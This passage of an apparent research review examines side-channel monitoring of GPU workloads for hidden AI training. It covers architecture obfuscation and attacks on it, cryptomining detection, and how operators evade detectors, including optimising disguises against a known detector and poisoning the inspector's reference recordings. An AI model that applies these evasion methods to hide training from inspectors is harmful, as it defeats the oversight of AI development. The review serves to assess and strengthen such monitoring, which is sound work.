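Researchers also publish attack papers to warn people about leaks, so assuming conditions that favour the spy is cautious. If the spy does worse in practice, the warning only overstated the risk. The same assumption is optimistic for an inspector, because the operator knows about the meter and can react to it.

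Cluster studies fall between these cases. Tang and colleagues wanted to recognise ordinary jobs, whose users gain nothing by disguising them. Copos and Peisert were looking for misuse, so the users they most wanted to catch would have had a reason to hide. They acknowledge that their results don't cover such users.

### Hiding a model's architecture

Security researchers have studied a similar contest, in which a network's owner knows about the spy and tries to hide the network's design. Li, He and colleagues (2021) built *NeurObfuscator*, a tool that changes how a network runs without changing its output, for example by splitting a layer into smaller ones. The GPU then runs a different sequence of kernels, and a spy who reads that sequence recovers the wrong architecture.

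Li and colleagues measured the spy's mistakes with the layer error rate:

layer error rate = corrections needed / layers in the real network

A correction adds, removes or replaces one layer. The rate can exceed 1, because the spy may report many layers that don't exist.

To find the best combination of changes, the researchers first trained predictors like those a spy would use, on recordings of thousands of random networks. They then ran a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates. It favoured versions of the network that produced large errors in the predictors' output and stayed close to a chosen limit on extra running time. The search usually settled after about 20 generations.

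Without obfuscation, the three predictors used against ResNet-18 had error rates of 0.004 or less on random test networks. After obfuscation, their output for ResNet-18 needed 44 corrections, an error rate of 2.44, and the network took only 2% longer to run. In a separate test, the tool made a convolution with 64 input and 128 output channels look like one with 207 and 93, and that layer also took 2% longer.

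These results are less reliable than they look, because the same predictors guided the search and scored its result. Li and colleagues never retrained the predictors on obfuscated networks. The 2.44 therefore measures the tool's success against the predictors used to optimise it, and a different predictor might have done better.

*NeuroUnlock* (Ahmadi, Alrahis and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the spy has a copy of the obfuscation tool and can therefore obfuscate thousands of known networks and learn how the tool changes them. The researchers did this with random networks, training a translation model, of the kind used for human languages, to turn each obfuscated sequence of layers back into the original.

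ReDLock, a proposed defence, chooses the changes to each layer at random so that the attacker has no fixed pattern to learn. It creates 20 versions of the network and keeps the one on which the ordinary attack makes the most errors.

| Defence and test networks | Error rate, ordinary attack | Error rate, attack trained on obfuscated networks | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurObfuscator, ResNet-18 (Li and colleagues) | 2.44 | Not tested | 2% |
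| NeurObfuscator, 200 random networks | 0.62 | 0.20 | Not stated |
| NeurObfuscator, well-known networks | 0.64 | 0.31 | 37% |
| ReDLock, 200 random networks | 0.74 | 0.60 | Not stated |
| ReDLock, well-known networks | 0.74 | 0.64 | About 100% |

Training on obfuscated examples removed about two thirds of the errors NeurObfuscator caused in random networks. The remaining error rate of 0.20 means a 20-layer network still needs about four corrections. The real figure might be higher, since Ahmadi and colleagues assumed that the spy would get the size of every layer right.

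The first row isn't directly comparable with the others. The same tool had an error rate of 2.44 in one paper and about 0.6 in the other, which used different networks and a different GPU. Nobody has measured how much retraining would reduce the 2.44 error rate.

ReDLock resisted the new attack much better, but it doubled the running time. Its inventors tested it only against the two attacks in the table.

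Other defences either protect less or slow the program more. Ahmadi and colleagues report that adding 5–30% random noise to the readings raised the DeepSniffer attack's error rate only from 0.08 to 0.16. Hardware that hides which memory addresses a program uses can protect the network's architecture, but it makes the program about ten times slower.

It is also unclear how much the recovered architecture helped the attack. The researchers used the architecture they had recovered for VGG-11 to design misleading images, which fooled the original network up to 75% of the time. Images designed with a publicly available ResNet-34, which required no side channel, fooled it 88% of the time on average.

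### The defences suggested against ModelSpy

Xiao and colleagues suggest two defences against ModelSpy, their antenna attack, but test neither. One is to jam the radio signal. The closest evidence that jamming would work is their Wi-Fi test, in which a nearby access point lowered label accuracy from 97.1% to 88.4%.

That access point was only handling a download, on a frequency close to the one the antenna was using, so a deliberate jammer might interfere more. But the GPU's signal covers a wide band, and jamming all of it would disrupt the owner's Wi-Fi too.

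The second suggestion is to run dummy networks on the same GPU to mask the real one. The researchers warn that this could slow the real network considerably, but give no figure. They used the same trained classifier throughout the Wi-Fi test, but an attacker who expected interference could include it in the training data and might recover some of the lost accuracy.

### What obfuscation implies for hidden training

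These defences hide which network is running, not whether training is taking place. An operator who splits up a network's layers still has to run backward passes and update the weights, so the error rates above don't predict how often a training detector would fail.

Li and colleagues needed no access to a real spy's software, because they could train their own predictors and run an automatic search for ways to fool them. An operator under inspection could do the same by building its own detector of training workloads. But Li and colleagues didn't test whether the result would also fool a predictor not used in the search, which an operator facing a secret detector would need to know.

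The results also depend heavily on whether the attacker or the defender adapts last, so two studies of the same defence can reach opposite conclusions. NeurObfuscator looked very effective while the attacker's predictors stayed the same, but much less effective once the attacker could learn from its output.

### Covert cryptomining

Cryptominers earn cryptocurrency by using computers to solve repetitive puzzles. Some secretly use other people's machines, which is called cryptojacking. These miners have a motive to hide, because the machine's owner will stop them if they are found.

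Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC*, looked for mining in data from hardware performance counters (the "HPC" of the title). According to Rahman and Tajdari, the study used two types of classifier, random forests and support vector machines, to recognise the workload. Gangwal and colleagues predicted that miners might escape detection by restricting their mining, but would earn less.

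Gangwal and Conti used magnetic signals to detect covert mining, and Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023) did so for GPUs in *MagTracer*, which Gargiulo and Kulp cite as an example of defensive monitoring. A GPU's emissions can also help a spy copy its owner's network, and four of the five MagTracer researchers later worked on ModelSpy.

Rahman and Tajdari compare a miner's lost income with the slowdown an operator suffers when disguising training. The comparison is useful, but the two penalties work differently. A miner who slows to a tenth of full speed earns about a tenth as much, but still profits because somebody else pays for the electricity. An operator who trains at a tenth of full speed must wait ten times as long for a finished model or use ten times as many GPUs. This penalty deters training only if the operator can neither tolerate the delay nor afford the extra hardware.

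Some of Rahman and Tajdari's disguises made training look like cryptomining, one of the workloads their classifier counted as non-training.

### From a fixed list to an operator who optimises

Tests of evasion differ in how much the evader can learn from the detector. In the simplest tests, researchers choose the disguises in advance and don't change them in response to the detector's results. In tests with rounds of retraining, the evader designs disguises against the current detector, the inspector retrains the detector on those disguises, and the evader tries again.

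The hardest test is an operator who optimises against the detector, as Li and colleagues' tool did against its predictors. Such an operator looks for the disguise d that solves

minimise C(d), subject to D(d) ≤ r

Here C(d) is the extra computation that disguise d requires, D(d) is the chance of detection over the whole training run, and r is the chance of detection that the operator will accept. A fixed list gives C and D for only a few disguises, and a search could find a successful one that requires less computation. The lowest C among the successful disguises on the list is therefore only an upper bound on the extra computation needed to evade detection.

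In the simulated datacentre study, Kimpson and colleagues assumed that the operator knew the detector, its threshold and the meter's specification, but not the random noise in the readings. Of their eight disguises, only uneven training steps hid more than half of the windows. A redesigned version of that disguise hid even more and needed only about a third as much extra computation as the first.

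This test is more demanding than an ordinary fixed list of disguises, but much less thorough than a full search. The researchers tested the disguises one at a time, although an operator could combine them, and they describe their search as limited. They also excluded operators who shift the training rhythm outside the range the detector searches.

Gargiulo and Kulp used a fixed list of four disguises. They say that these aren't a comprehensive test of adversarial behaviour, and they released their recordings so that others could develop stronger ones. They added a rule to catch the disguise that worked best, but gave the evader no chance to respond. That disguise updates only a small fraction of the model's weights, which limits what the operator can train. Gargiulo and Kulp suggest looking for disguises without this limitation.

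Kimpson also used a fixed list of disguises, and states that they did not adapt to the detector. The recordings don't include the type of disguise that most reduced detection in both earlier studies of single GPUs, so the near-perfect detection rate doesn't show that the one-class monitor would have caught it. Kimpson contrasts these tests with the threat that Scher and Thiergart describe, in which a well-resourced state can run any code to imitate permitted activity.

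Kimpson tested whether an operator could defeat the monitor by interfering with the inspector's reference recordings, which the other studies did not test. Adding 18 five-second windows of training (a minute and a half) to the 340 windows used to set the threshold (about half an hour) reduced detection of one hidden run to zero. The monitor still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training, so a test on such training wouldn't have exposed the problem. These tests were exploratory, and the added training came from Kimpson's existing recordings. An operator who could choose what to add might need less.

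Rahman and Tajdari's study is the only one of the four with repeated rounds of retraining. Its last round also came closest to testing an operator who optimises, because the evader could inspect the previous classifier, run a copy of it alongside the workload, and adjust the workload as the score changed. These methods evaded that classifier up to 94% of the time.

The experiment ended once the inspector had retrained the classifier, so the evader never got to respond to the final version.
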